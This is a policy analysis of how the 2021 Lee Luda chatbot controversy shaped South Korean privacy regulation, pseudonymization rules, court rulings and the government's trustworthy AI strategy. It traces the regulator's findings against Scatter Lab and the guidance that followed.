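# How the Lee Luda Chatbot Controversy Influenced South Korean AI and Data Policy

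## The chatbot, the regulator's decision and the policies already under way

Lee Luda (also written Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and it drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab already ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the emotions in conversations that users submitted from the messaging app KakaoTalk. The company built the chatbot from those conversations.

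In early January 2021, people who chatted with Lee Luda complained about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, while users of Science of Love objected that Scatter Lab had taken their private messages without proper consent. Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* dates the company's apology to 13 January, which puts the start of the controversy at about 8 January. Accounts of how long the chatbot was online range from two weeks to a month. KOCCA's *AI Chatbot Faces Class Action Suit over Privacy Leak* (2021), dated Saturday 16 January, places the suspension early that week, so Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda just under three weeks after launch.

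The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. In its apology, the company maintained that its way of obtaining consent raised no legal issue. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that two days later the company promised to discard the chatbot's database and deep-learning model once the investigation ended. It still insisted that it had removed identifying details from the database. It is harder to tell how much the episode changed South Korean policy, because ministries were already preparing AI rules before the public had heard of the chatbot.

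### Pseudonymized information and the research exemption

The PIPC enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the general data protection law. A company that relies on consent under PIPA must tell people why it wants their data and use it only for that purpose. A February 2020 amendment opened another route. Kim explains in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토* that lawmakers added "pseudonymized information" to the law to encourage the use of data while still protecting the people behind it.

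Pseudonymized information is personal data altered so that no one can identify a person from it without additional information. A hospital might replace each patient's name with a code and lock the list of codes away. Because the list still exists, the records remain personal data under PIPA and still need safeguards, whereas anonymized data can no longer be traced to anyone. Under the research exemption in Article 28-2(1), an organisation may process pseudonymized information without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. Under Article 28-2(2), anyone who passes such information to a third party must leave out anything that could be used to identify a particular individual.

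These rules took effect on 5 August 2020, less than five months before Lee Luda's launch, and they looked generous to AI companies. The law firm Shin & Kim advised clients in *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021) that PIPA permits pseudonymization for developing new services. But pseudonymization is harder with unstructured data, which has no fixed format, such as chat text, speech, photographs and video. An engineer can delete the column of names from a table, but a name, street or phone number can appear in any sentence of a chat log. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, considered it very difficult in practice to find and remove every such detail, and noted that a company could hardly judge how much removal was enough.

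On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that will loosen the law. Developers will be able to use some lawfully collected personal data for AI without pseudonymizing it, an option Scatter Lab did not have, subject to extra safeguards and the PIPC's review. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), the amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so not before late February 2027.

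### The PIPC decision of 28 April 2021

After about 100 days, the PIPC found Scatter Lab guilty of eight violations of PIPA. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* also lists eight violations.

| Where | What the PIPC found |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failure to notify users clearly and obtain their consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collection of data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
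| Text At and Science of Love | Processing of information about sexual life without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failure to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failure to destroy or store separately the data of users inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collection of data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
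| Lee Luda | Use of KakaoTalk messages for training and operation, beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Release of pseudonymized information that contained identifying details |

Any app company could commit the first six of the eight violations in the table. Only the last two concern how a company builds an AI system, and they matter most for later policy.

The PIPC's finding on the purpose of data use covered about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 people. Scatter Lab had included the words "new service development" in the privacy policies of its two apps and treated logging in as agreement. The PIPC did not accept this as consent. According to Park, the commission reasoned that users could hardly have agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people, and that they could not have foreseen a chatbot like Lee Luda from that phrase alone.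 It also saw a risk of harm that users could not have predicted.

Scatter Lab trained the model on all 9.4 billion messages without deleting or encrypting the names, mobile numbers and addresses in them. It also built a response database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and the chatbot answered each user by selecting a message from it. Users could therefore receive a stranger's private message word for word.

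The PIPC held that both uses went beyond the purpose of collection. It is less clear whether it also treated the response database as a separate violation. Park and Shin & Kim both write that the commission found a further breach in the sharing of messages from that database without pseudonymization, but their accounts are not independent, since Park was a partner at Shin & Kim. Jo's list does not include this breach. It mentions the database only among the facts and identifies the breach as use beyond purpose. On either reading, the commission's reasoning about consent relied on the exposure of conversations to other people, which comes far more from running the chatbot than from training it. The decision therefore left open whether other companies could train a model on old chat logs under the research exemption if they properly pseudonymized the text first.

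Between October 2019 and January 2021, Scatter Lab kept AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 names of city districts or neighbourhoods, along with people's gender and relationships (friends or lovers, for instance). Scatter Lab admitted in January that its automatic filter for real names had missed some. The PIPC treated the messages as pseudonymized information and found that sharing them broke Article 28-2(2) because they still contained identifying details.

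None of the three services checked users' ages. Yonhap puts the number of children under 14 at 48,000 for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Lee Luda, or 207,000 in all.

The penalties totalled 103.3 million won (then about US$92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. This was roughly 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company used. The PIPC also issued corrective orders. The case was the first in which the South Korean government had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, and the commissioners did not find it easy. "Even the experts did not agree," the chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said in remarks quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Yoon hoped the result would guide other AI companies, and the commission announced a checklist for developers, which it issued a month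 later.

None of the eight violations concerns the chatbot's hateful remarks about minorities, which had set off much of the public anger. The PIPC polices personal data, and it punished Scatter Lab for how the company had collected, used and released it. Tracing the case's influence therefore means treating privacy, on which there was a formal ruling, separately from discrimination, on which there was only public controversy.

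### The damages suit

Users began signing up to sue before the regulator made its decision. In January 2021 a notice on a joint-litigation website invited people to take part, and Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reported 286 applicants by the evening of 21 January.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025, after more than four years. According to the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the company relied on the research exemption, arguing that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that training the model counted as scientific research. The court rejected both arguments and found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, about 580 to 2,300 times the regulator's penalty per head. Scatter Lab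 appealed, Lee reported that July in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

The judgment deals more directly with AI training than the accounts of the 2021 decision do, but it came too late to shape the policies discussed here. By June 2025, the PIPC had long since issued its first AI guidance, and the National Assembly had already passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law.

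IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says the Scatter Lab case confirmed that PIPA applies to AI training data, but it traces the PIPC's toughest remedy, model deletion, to a January 2025 decision about the payment company Kakao Pay. In 2021, Scatter Lab had voluntarily offered to discard its model.

### What was already under way

On 24 December 2020, one day after Lee Luda's launch, the government finalised a plan for AI legislation. 관계부처 합동's *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a joint roadmap of the ministries concerned, contains 30 tasks for changing laws, guidelines and institutions. A working group of 40 academics and lawyers met 29 times between March and September to propose tasks, and the ministries settled the list in November and December, so the roadmap could not have been a response to the chatbot.

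Several of the tasks resemble measures that followed the controversy:

| Task in the December 2020 roadmap | Responsible body | Due |
|---|---|---|
| National AI ethics standards | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | December 2020 |
| Rights to an explanation of automated decisions and to object to them | PIPC | First half of 2021 |
| Review of the rules on combining data sets and on safeguards for pseudonymized information | PIPC | Second half of 2021 |
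| Guideline for companies' own supervision of their algorithms | MSIT | Second half of 2021 |
| Guideline on disclosing and explaining algorithms | MSIT and the Fair Trade Commission | Second half of 2021 |
| AI ethics curriculum | MSIT and the Ministry of Education | Second half of 2021 |
| Technical standards for AI in high-risk fields | MSIT | Second half of 2022 |

Shortly before Lee Luda illustrated similar harms, the ministries had also named biased data, algorithmic discrimination and invasion of privacy as problems to solve. They took their examples from abroad: Amazon's recruiting software, which disadvantaged women; the American crime-prediction program COMPAS; and smart speakers that recorded people at home. Even against bias and misuse, they planned to begin with non-binding standards and self-regulation by companies. The government had therefore already scheduled a good part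 of such a programme when MSIT led a strategy for trustworthy AI in May 2021.

None of the roadmap's 30 tasks deals with chat text or any other unstructured data, and none proposes a general AI law. The planned review of pseudonymization was about safeguards and the procedure for combining data sets, and a decree already required the PIPC to re-examine part of those rules every year. The roadmap therefore cannot explain later policy on unstructured data or a general AI law, although that alone does not show that Lee Luda was the cause.

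The government completed the first task in the table before the roadmap itself. It adopted the 2020 ethics standards on 23 December, the same day Scatter Lab launched the chatbot. The standards consist of three principles (human dignity, the public good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including privacy protection, respect for diversity and sound data management. The ministries had compared 25 sets of AI principles from South Korea and abroad, and they chose to issue ethics standards rather than a law. South Korea therefore already had norms against both of the things that people would hold against Lee Luda, but it had no means of making companies follow them and no penalty for those that didn't.

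Work on rights over automated decisions also began before the scandal. The roadmap criticized the existing rules for letting people demand an explanation or object only when a machine had scored their credit, under a separate credit information law. On 6 January 2021, about two days before the controversy broke out, the PIPC published a proposal to write such rights into PIPA for automated decisions in general. They have been in force since March 2024. Because the proposal came first, the Lee Luda controversy cannot have been their origin. The rights also fit the case poorly, because they protect people about whom a computer system makes a decision, while Scatter Lab's users were harmed by the reuse of their messages.

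Members of the National Assembly had also been filing AI bills since July 2020, when Lee Sang-min filed the first. On 15 December, eight days before Lee Luda's launch, Lee Byung-hoon of the Democratic Party announced an amendment to the Framework Act on Science and Technology. Under the amendment, according to Yoon's *Assemblyman Lee Byung-hoon*, AI research was to put human dignity first and keep systems under human control, developers were to prepare for malfunctions and share information about risks, and the government and companies were to compensate people for accidents. Lee Byung-hoon argued that existing law promoted AI without doing enough to make it safe.

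## Privacy guidance that matches the regulator's findings

The PIPC promised its checklist for AI developers on 28 April 2021, the day it fined Scatter Lab, and settled the contents within two weeks. Koo reported on 12 May, in *PIPC to Release 'AI-related Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist'*, that the checklist would have 16 items and 54 points to confirm, and the version released on 31 May has the same numbers. The commission had probably begun drafting it during the investigation, since two weeks is a short time for such a document.

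The PIPC's *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), or PIPC self-checklist, is a voluntary tool, but 12 of its 16 items restate duties that every company already had under PIPA. It does not mention Lee Luda or Scatter Lab by name. The press drew the connection at once, in Koo's *"Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident" Personal Information Commission Releases AI Self-Inspection Checklist*. The article does not attribute the headline's phrase to any official, but it reports the PIPC's explanation that the checklist reflects privacy violations by AI services and the concerns of industry. Scatter Lab was the only AI company the commission had penalised for indiscriminate use of personal data until then, so Lee Luda was almost certainly among the cases it meant.

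### The checklist against the decision

Each of the eight violations has a counterpart in the checklist. The table combines the two that concern children.

| What the PIPC punished | Matching part of the checklist | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear notice and consent in the two apps | Item 3: tell people specifically what they are agreeing to | PIPA, with a new example for AI |
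| Collection of data from children under 14 | Item 3: obtain a guardian's consent | PIPA |
| Processing of information about sexual life | Item 3: obtain separate consent for sensitive information | PIPA |
| Keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts | Item 9: destroy data that is no longer needed | PIPA |
| Keeping the data of inactive users with other data | Item 9: destroy it or store it separately after a year | PIPA |
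| Use of messages for Lee Luda beyond the purpose of collection | Items 6 and 7: stay within the purpose or find another legal basis | PIPA, with new explanations for AI |
| Release of messages on GitHub | Item 7: leave out identifying details, and anonymize data before publishing it | PIPA and two PIPC documents of 2020 |

Most of these matches are weak evidence of influence. The checklist covers nearly all of PIPA, from planning a service to handling a data leak, so it would have matched almost any set of violations. The PIPC would have told AI companies to get a guardian's consent for children even if Scatter Lab had checked every user's age.

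The rule on publication predates the controversy, although it could be read as a response to the GitHub release. In item 7, the PIPC warns that companies can hardly ever publish pseudonymized information lawfully, because an unknown reader may hold other information that identifies a person. It cites page 224 of its own December 2020 commentary on PIPA for this warning. The instruction to anonymize such data before publishing it comes from a September 2020 guideline.

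The advice on consent is much closer to the case, and the PIPC cites no earlier guidance for it. A company that wants consent for "developing a new AI service" must explain what the service is and how it will use the data, in enough detail for people to understand and predict the use. The PIPC's model wording includes the name of the social network the conversation data comes from, the name of the service whose chatbot algorithm it will train, and the number of months it will be kept. In the PIPC's example of invalid consent, a company puts a sweeping purpose in its privacy policy, supplies a link and counts people as having agreed although they never read it. Scatter Lab had done almost exactly this by listing "new service development" in its privacy policy and treating a login as consent.

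The PIPC also cites no earlier guidance when it explains where AI research ends. PIPA defines scientific research broadly to include technology development, testing and privately funded work. In item 7 the commission accepts that modelling, training and testing an AI system can therefore count as research, but considers that running an AI service generally does not. A company may still do research while its service is running, for instance to improve the algorithm. However, it may not use other people's pseudonymized messages directly in the service unless it clearly informs those people and gets further consent, or anonymizes the messages first. Lee Luda's response database, which sent users' messages to strangers, is the obvious example of such direct use.

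The commission adds that a company using chat text must hide details in the conversation that could identify anyone and information that could intrude on someone's private life, as well as who is speaking. The principle was already established, since the PIPC refers readers to the September 2020 guideline for examples of identifying details, but applying it to chat was new. Scatter Lab had not hidden this information within conversations when it trained its model.

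The English version of the PIPC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021) uses "pseudonymized" in two places where the Korean text requires anonymization, one about using other people's data in a running service and the other about publishing it. Foreign developers relying on the English could have concluded that pseudonymization, the weaker treatment, was enough in both situations. On its page of English *Guidelines*, the PIPC calls its translations unofficial and refers readers to its Korean website for fuller information.

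### A worked example: three routes to a chatbot

Suppose a company runs an app that suggests replies to difficult messages. Users paste in conversations with friends, partners or colleagues. After three years the company holds millions of messages and wants to build a chatbot that talks like a friend.

The company can ask users for specific consent. The request would name the pasted conversations as the data, training the new chatbot as the purpose and, say, 12 months as the storage period. Users must be free to refuse and keep using the reply app. This works for current users who agree, but not for people who have closed their accounts, whose messages the company should already have destroyed. PIPA also protects anyone else the text identifies, which can include the friend or colleague at the other end of the conversation, and the company has no easy way to ask them. Consent to training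 does not extend to showing a message to a stranger, so the company would have to explain that use and get agreement to it as well.

If the company doesn't get new consent, it can argue that the chatbot is reasonably related to its original purpose for collecting the messages. It has to weigh how closely the purposes are connected, whether users could have predicted the new use, whether it harms their interests and how well the company protects the data. It must also publish its criteria in its privacy policy beforehand. The PIPC expects that using conversations to improve the service that collected them will normally pass this test, so the company could train a better reply-suggestion tool. But a chatbot companion is a separate product, and the commission had just ruled that users of Scatter Lab's apps could not have foreseen one. A chatbot inside the same app that coached people on their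 replies would be harder to classify, and the checklist contains no such example.

The remaining route is pseudonymization for research, which lets the company train and test a model without consent. Before training, the company must leave out the data of users who have asked it not to pseudonymize their information. It then removes names, addresses and revealing private details from the conversations, reviews the result and removes more if it finds a problem. It must stop before launch if the chatbot would answer with stored messages, as Lee Luda did. If the model composes its own sentences, the company is not clearly using anyone's messages in the service, and the checklist does not settle whether the research exemption still applies after launch.

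The 2025 judgment in the damages suit made this route riskier, because the court refused to treat training Lee Luda as scientific research. The PIPC had written only that AI training can count as research, so the two positions are compatible. Still, a company that relied on the checklist alone would be taking a risk, at least while Scatter Lab's appeal was undecided.

### Industry's doubts and the PIPC's later guidance

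Companies complained more about not knowing how to avoid a penalty than about the penalty itself. Shin & Kim warned clients in May 2021 that the decision had created considerable risk for anyone using unstructured data, and that it was probably only the beginning of regulation. Park argued that the authorities should not punish a company for missing identifying details in a chat log without intent or gross negligence, since nobody can be sure of finding them all. He also wanted lawmakers to define the fair use of data. These are the views of lawyers who advise such companies, but the PIPC later conceded that finding every identifying detail can't be guaranteed.

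The commission's first answer, in the checklist, was that companies should use the best pseudonymization methods currently available, then check and correct the results. Developers could learn from this what to look for in chat text, but not how much they had to remove. In June 2021 the commission explained the checklist to members of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association and the Korea Startup Forum and collected their opinions, as Koo reported in *Personal Information Protection Commission Holds 2nd Briefing Session*.

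By the time the PIPC published a broader AI policy, on 3 August 2023, public debate had moved on to ChatGPT. The press release for *인공지능 시대 안전한 개인정보 활용 정책방향* (2023), a policy for the safe use of personal information in the age of AI, opens with ChatGPT and the rise of large language models. It then discusses companies' uncertainty about the law in an industry whose sales had grown from 1.9 trillion won in 2020 to nearly 4 trillion won in 2022. It does not mention Lee Luda. The PIPC also wrote that there had been no separate standard for handling personal data in AI development, although it had already published its own checklist. The commission did draw on legal interpretations, court rulings and its own past decisions. The Scatter Lab decision is an obvious candidate, but the press release does not identify any of them.

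The PIPC kept its 2021 position that AI development can fall under the research exemption, but it now acknowledged that developers cannot remove every risk in advance. It said it would judge their precautions by how much effort they had made to reduce risk. This comes close to what Park had asked for, though it is not a formal exemption from punishment. The PIPC also planned a review in which it would work out with a company, normally within 60 days, how a project could comply with PIPA. It would not penalise a company that properly carried out the agreed measures. Had this review existed earlier, the owner of the reply app could have taken its chatbot plan to the PIPC before training anything.

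The same policy scheduled rules on pseudonymizing unstructured data for December 2023. The PIPC issued them in February 2024, almost three years after the decision. Its earlier guidelines had covered only structured data, such as tables, and according to the law firm Hwawoo (2024) there had been strong calls to extend them. Shin & Kim's summary of the revision, *개인정보보호위원회, 비정형데이터 가명처리 관련 '가명정보 처리 가이드라인' 개정* (2024), also cites soaring demand for unstructured data and companies' uncertainty about the right method, but does not mention Lee Luda.

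The content nevertheless comes closer to the Lee Luda problem than anything the PIPC had issued since the checklist. The commission conceded that no technology can detect and treat every identifying detail in unstructured data. It recommended three precautions:

- keep evidence that the chosen technique is suitable and reliable;
- inspect the output after applying the technique;
- have reviewers, preferably with a majority from outside the company, examine both.

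Techniques for pseudonymizing text include masking words by rule, searching for patterns such as the format of a phone number, and using AI to find identifying details. IAPP's *PIPC revises pseudonymized information processing guidelines* reports that if a project needs some identifying information, the developer must compensate by pseudonymizing the other information more heavily, restricting access and software, and requiring a security pledge. The PIPC also told companies to keep monitoring for risks to individuals after launching an AI service.

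The PIPC's revision includes seven worked scenarios. One is the creation of an AI chatbot that can converse in Korean, three are medical, two concern road traffic and one concerns training for call-centre staff. The Lee Luda controversy may explain why a chatbot is included, but it does not explain the rules for X-rays and traffic cameras.

Guidance on other sources of training data did little to help chat companies. Because developers were training models on text from websites, the PIPC explained in July 2024 when they may use publicly available personal data. According to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 'AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서' 배포* (2024), that guide does not cover private conversations. The commission also included generative AI services in its revised guidelines for writing privacy policies, which Digital Today covered in April 2026. In May 2026 it published a guide for people who use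 generative AI. Digital Today reports that the commission chose the guide's eight topics from public complaints, policy proposals and major consultation cases.

From late 2025 the PIPC concentrated on making data easier to use. In December it announced that it would relax rules on pseudonymized data that critics blamed for holding back the AI industry, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Commission Eases Pseudonymized Data Regulations to Advance AI Development*. It adopted revised guidelines on 31 March 2026, which MLex's *South Korea releases updated data pseudonymization guidelines* describes as more flexible and closer to how developers actually work. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted revised guidelines on processing of pseudonymised information* (2026) explains that the guidelines class use inside an organisation as low risk and sharing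 with a third party as medium or high risk, depending on how tightly the organisation controls the setting in which the recipient uses the data. This distinction is consistent with the 2021 decision, in which exposure to other people was a major factor, but any privacy regulator could have made it without the Lee Luda case.

The PIPA amendment of August 2026 goes further. Developers who want to skip pseudonymization will have to show either that using pseudonymized or anonymized data would make the project difficult or severely limit it, or that they need personal information to develop AI in the public interest. The PIPC attributes the change to developers' persistent demand for high-quality training data and does not mention Lee Luda. The amendment would probably not have helped Scatter Lab, because it covers only lawfully collected data. It does address the industry's 2021 complaint through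 legislation, as Park had wanted, by relaxing some of the restrictions that made chat data so difficult to use.

### Civic groups' demands and the Kakao Pay order

Asia Economy reported that civic groups called for strict punishment of Scatter Lab on 13 January 2021 and criticised companies for treating personal information solely as an economic resource. "Ethical compliance should not rely on goodwill," they argued, and they demanded clear legal norms. This criticism applies most to PIPA's research exemption, because it lets companies use people's data for commercial research without asking them.

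The PIPC responded by setting out the exemption's limits. It said that operating a service mostly does not count as "research", and it reminded companies that people can demand a halt to pseudonymization before it happens. The Seoul High Court took the same view of that right. Kim criticises the judgment, arguing that if individuals can stop a company from pseudonymizing their data, they can stop the research that the exemption was meant to allow. For the civic groups, the weakness of the PIPC's response was that it put its interpretation of the exemption in a voluntary checklist, when they had asked for law.

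Enforcement was tougher in a later case. In January 2025 the PIPC found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay, the Chinese payment service. Alipay had used the data to build "NSF scores" (from "non-sufficient funds") without the users' knowledge or consent. According to an IAPP opinion article by the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, the commission imposed 8.3 billion won in fines and ordered Alipay to erase the scoring algorithm.

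The fines were about 80 times Scatter Lab's, but the case involved far more people, so they came to just over 200 won per person, not much more than in 2021. The main difference was the order to delete the model, because a company that only pays a fine can keep profiting from the data it misused. Neither Jo nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions such an order in the 2021 decision.

Min presents the two cases as a progression. They happened in that order, but there is less evidence that one led to the other. According to Min, the PIPC justified the deletion by the illegal transfer of data to China, an issue that did not arise with Lee Luda. The US Federal Trade Commission had also occasionally required companies to destroy algorithms, so there was a foreign precedent.

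## Ministry documents that cite the case by name

The trustworthy AI strategy names Lee Luda four times. MSIT led the strategy, which appeared on 13 May 2021 under the joint byline 관계부처 합동 ("the ministries concerned"). The PIPC's checklist, issued less than three weeks later, does not name the chatbot. The strategy is the clearest official evidence that the controversy reached general AI policy. But a government can cite a scandal to support measures it had already planned, so it matters what the ministries used each mention to argue and how many of their measures dealt with chatbots.

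### Four mentions of Lee Luda

In the summary, the ministries say that the rapid spread of AI has caused unexpected social problems. A footnote gives three examples: Lee Luda, a 2018 deepfake video of Barack Obama, and a "psychopath AI" that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the same year.

A table at the start of the main text lists the same three cases. The ministries write that Lee Luda closed about a month after launch because of sexual conversations and hate speech about sexual minorities. The other two cases are the deepfake, in which a synthetic Obama insulted Donald Trump, and the system that MIT researchers deliberately trained on antisocial material. Only Lee Luda was a service that the public used. The ministries treat all three as cases in which AI reflects society's ethical problems or people abuse the technology. For Lee Luda, the table covers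 the chatbot's offensive remarks, which lay outside the PIPC's remit, and does not mention private messages.

The longest mention of the case is in the ministries' explanation of why AI needs a policy on trust. They distinguish problems that arise from how machine learning works, such as Amazon's biased recruiting software, from problems that arise from how people use AI. They put Lee Luda in the second group, along with a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice to steal €220,000. They describe Lee Luda as a "complex problem" involving possible privacy violations in building and training the chatbot, biased data and algorithms, and users' sexual harassment of the chatbot. The ministries conclude from these cases that the country needs better rules and wider ethical awareness to prevent misuse.

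The ministry wrote of "possible" privacy violations even though the PIPC had found eight violations 15 days earlier. The ministry had probably drafted the passage before the decision and not updated it. If so, it was responding to the public controversy and not to the regulator's findings.

The last mention is in a footnote to the ministries' argument that small companies and start-ups without enough staff or funds struggle to write ethical principles and follow them. There the ministries note that Scatter Lab, the start-up behind Lee Luda, had raised 5 billion won from SoftBank and that its chief executive had appeared on a Forbes list of young leaders. They presumably meant that if even this company had failed, poorer ones would need help. But the example also supports the conclusion that Scatter Lab's problem was not a lack of money, in which case subsidised advice would not have solved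 it.

Lee Luda is the only South Korean case among the strategy's dozen or so incidents. The December 2020 roadmap had relied on foreign examples, so the controversy gave the ministries a domestic one. Cha reports in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* that the science minister, Choi Ki-young, said at the launch that "the recent chatbot incident" had left society with many challenges. Yet much of the ministries' other evidence was older. In a December 2020 survey, only 55 of 456 citizens said they would let AI make an important personal decision for them. A 2020 index had ranked South Korea 21st of 34 countries for responsible use of AI.

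The strategy was also a plan for carrying out the 2020 ethics standards, which came before the Lee Luda controversy. The press sometimes got this sequence wrong. In a column on foreign regulation, Cha wrote that South Korea established basic principles of AI ethics after the "Iruda Incident", though the column's last paragraph dates them to the previous December. Asia Economy had already quoted Choi on their release in November 2020.

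Scholars have made a broader version of the same claim. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* says the controversy "inaugurated" nationwide debate on AI ethics, but *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) dates the Korean debate on AI governance to the mid-2010s. The controversy may well have brought the subject to a much larger public, but officials and companies were already discussing it.

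### What the strategy planned for chatbots

The strategy contains ten tasks to be completed by 2025. Its central idea is a three-step process for anyone building an AI product. A developer would first consult a guidebook that turns general principles into technical and ethical requirements. The company or an outside party would then test the finished product against those requirements, using a common verification system. If the product passed, the company could apply to an industry association for a certificate. Certification would be voluntary, with possible rewards such as priority in government purchasing. However, the ministries would consider state certification in fields such as medicine and transport.

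Other tasks concerned AI already in use. Providers of high-risk AI would be legally required to tell people about it before providing the service. The ministries promised only to study, over the medium to long term, rights for users to refuse such AI, demand an explanation or object to the result, although Cha reported that users would have these rights. The ministries also planned to use an existing power in the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization to assess AI's effects on society, starting with public services such as traffic systems. Ethics checklists were due for developers in 2021 and for providers and users in 2022.

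| Measure | Mention of chatbots | Models and sources the ministries cite |
|---|---|---|
| Developer guidebook | None | 2020 ethics standards, PIPC self-checklist, OECD principles, EU data protection law and AI bill |
| Verification system | Example of a low-risk product | None |
| Voluntary certification | Pilot on smart speakers and chatbots | Ethics charters of South Korean companies |
| Notice of high-risk AI | None | EU AI bill and data protection law |
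| Impact assessment | None | Existing South Korean law, with Canadian and EU examples |
| Ethics checklists | None | 2020 ethics standards and an EU online checklist |
| Online platform for public consultation | None | European AI Alliance, an EU forum with over 4,000 participants |
| Research on explainable, fair and robust AI | None | US and EU research programmes |

The ministries chose smart speakers and chatbots for the certification pilot because many people used them and the ministries expected them to raise ethical problems. Lee Luda very likely influenced the choice of chatbots, since it was the only chatbot among the incidents in the strategy. Smart speakers were already on the roadmap's list of privacy problems before the controversy.

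In the verification example, however, the ministries put chatbots in a low-risk group and self-driving cars in a high-risk one. The car needs all five of the listed safety checks, including duplicate sources of input data and a way to avoid danger in situations its designers did not foresee, while the chatbot only needs abnormal data kept out of its training. This is compatible with the pilot because the table covers only safety, and a chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone physically. But the ministries drew up no similar table for fairness or privacy, where Lee Luda had failed. They also left privacy out of the five core elements of trustworthy AI, noting only that people were discussing it as a possible addition.

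The duty to give notice would probably not have applied to Lee Luda either. The ministries had yet to define high-risk AI, but they reproduced the EU's proposed list, which covered uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A chatbot for casual conversation fit none of its eight categories. Also, Scatter Lab had advertised Lee Luda as "Your first AI friend", so users already knew it was AI. The sample questions for the ethics checklist were more relevant. One asks whether developers used personal information to train the system, and another whether they can trace where the training data came from. Either question could have alerted Scatter Lab to its problem, but the company would not have been required to act on them.

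Cha judged the South Korean approach closer to the American one because it relied on companies to regulate themselves. The ministries described US policy in those terms, as an effort to avoid excessive regulation while industry developed its own principles and tools. But many of the specific instruments had European models, and most of what the ministries proposed had some foreign precedent. The Lee Luda controversy strengthened the case for acting, but the ministries kept the self-regulation they had planned in the roadmap.

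### The policy forum and Scatter Lab's checklist

MSIT presented drafts of the ethics checklist, the developer guidebook and a framework for ethics education at a public seminar in November 2021 (The Asia Business Daily, *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*). In February 2022 it launched the AI ethics policy forum, with 30 experts from industry, education, law and other fields.

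Scatter Lab, whose chatbot the ministries had cited as a warning, soon had a prominent place there, helping to show others how to practise AI ethics. Cha writes in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that at the second meeting, on 8 June, the company reported on a chatbot ethics checklist it was developing and on its improvements to a new version of the chatbot. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, presented the final draft of the checklist on 26 August.

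Oh explains that Scatter Lab first issued ethical guidelines on its own in early 2022. That August it replaced them with the checklist, which it wrote with the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI, a government-funded research institute), academics, lawyers and civic groups. MSIT and KISDI also ran the forum, together with the Telecommunications Technology Association. Government bodies therefore helped shape the checklist, but it was still Scatter Lab's own code, which the company was responsible for following and which carried no penalty.

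The checklist follows the ten requirements of the 2020 ethics standards. Scatter Lab also used it to discuss where the first chatbot had failed and what the company would do differently. According to Oh, the company's answers were mainly technical and concerned data collection, user privacy protection and model training.

Oh finds the checklist much weaker on gender. Men's online forums had circulated instructions for turning Lee Luda into a "sex slave" before the hate speech became a scandal. Scatter Lab addressed sexual harassment in one sentence, saying it had considered the issue seriously, and did not reconsider giving the chatbot the persona of a young woman. It disclosed that it had filtered out conversations about military service and professional work because they did not suit a female student. Oh argues that the company thus treated a design problem as an engineering one. This criticism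 of the document is fair, but it does not establish that the persona caused the abuse. Oh acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows how much sexual or hateful material the original conversations contained.

The technical changes addressed the PIPC's main concern. For the new version, Scatter Lab had a model generate the chatbot's replies instead of reusing sentences that people had written, and it pseudonymized the personal information in the training data. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that 99.56% of replies in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. The company based its new measures against abusive users on the checklist, so the document affected how at least one chatbot operated.

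MSIT wanted the work to reach other companies. Cha writes in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* that the ministry planned to publish model checklists for chatbots, crisis detection and writing software. The last two topics came from companies that spoke at the same meeting. Alchera had put its wildfire-detection system through technical verification, and the other company made AI writing tools. Chatbots were therefore most likely on the list because Scatter Lab took part.

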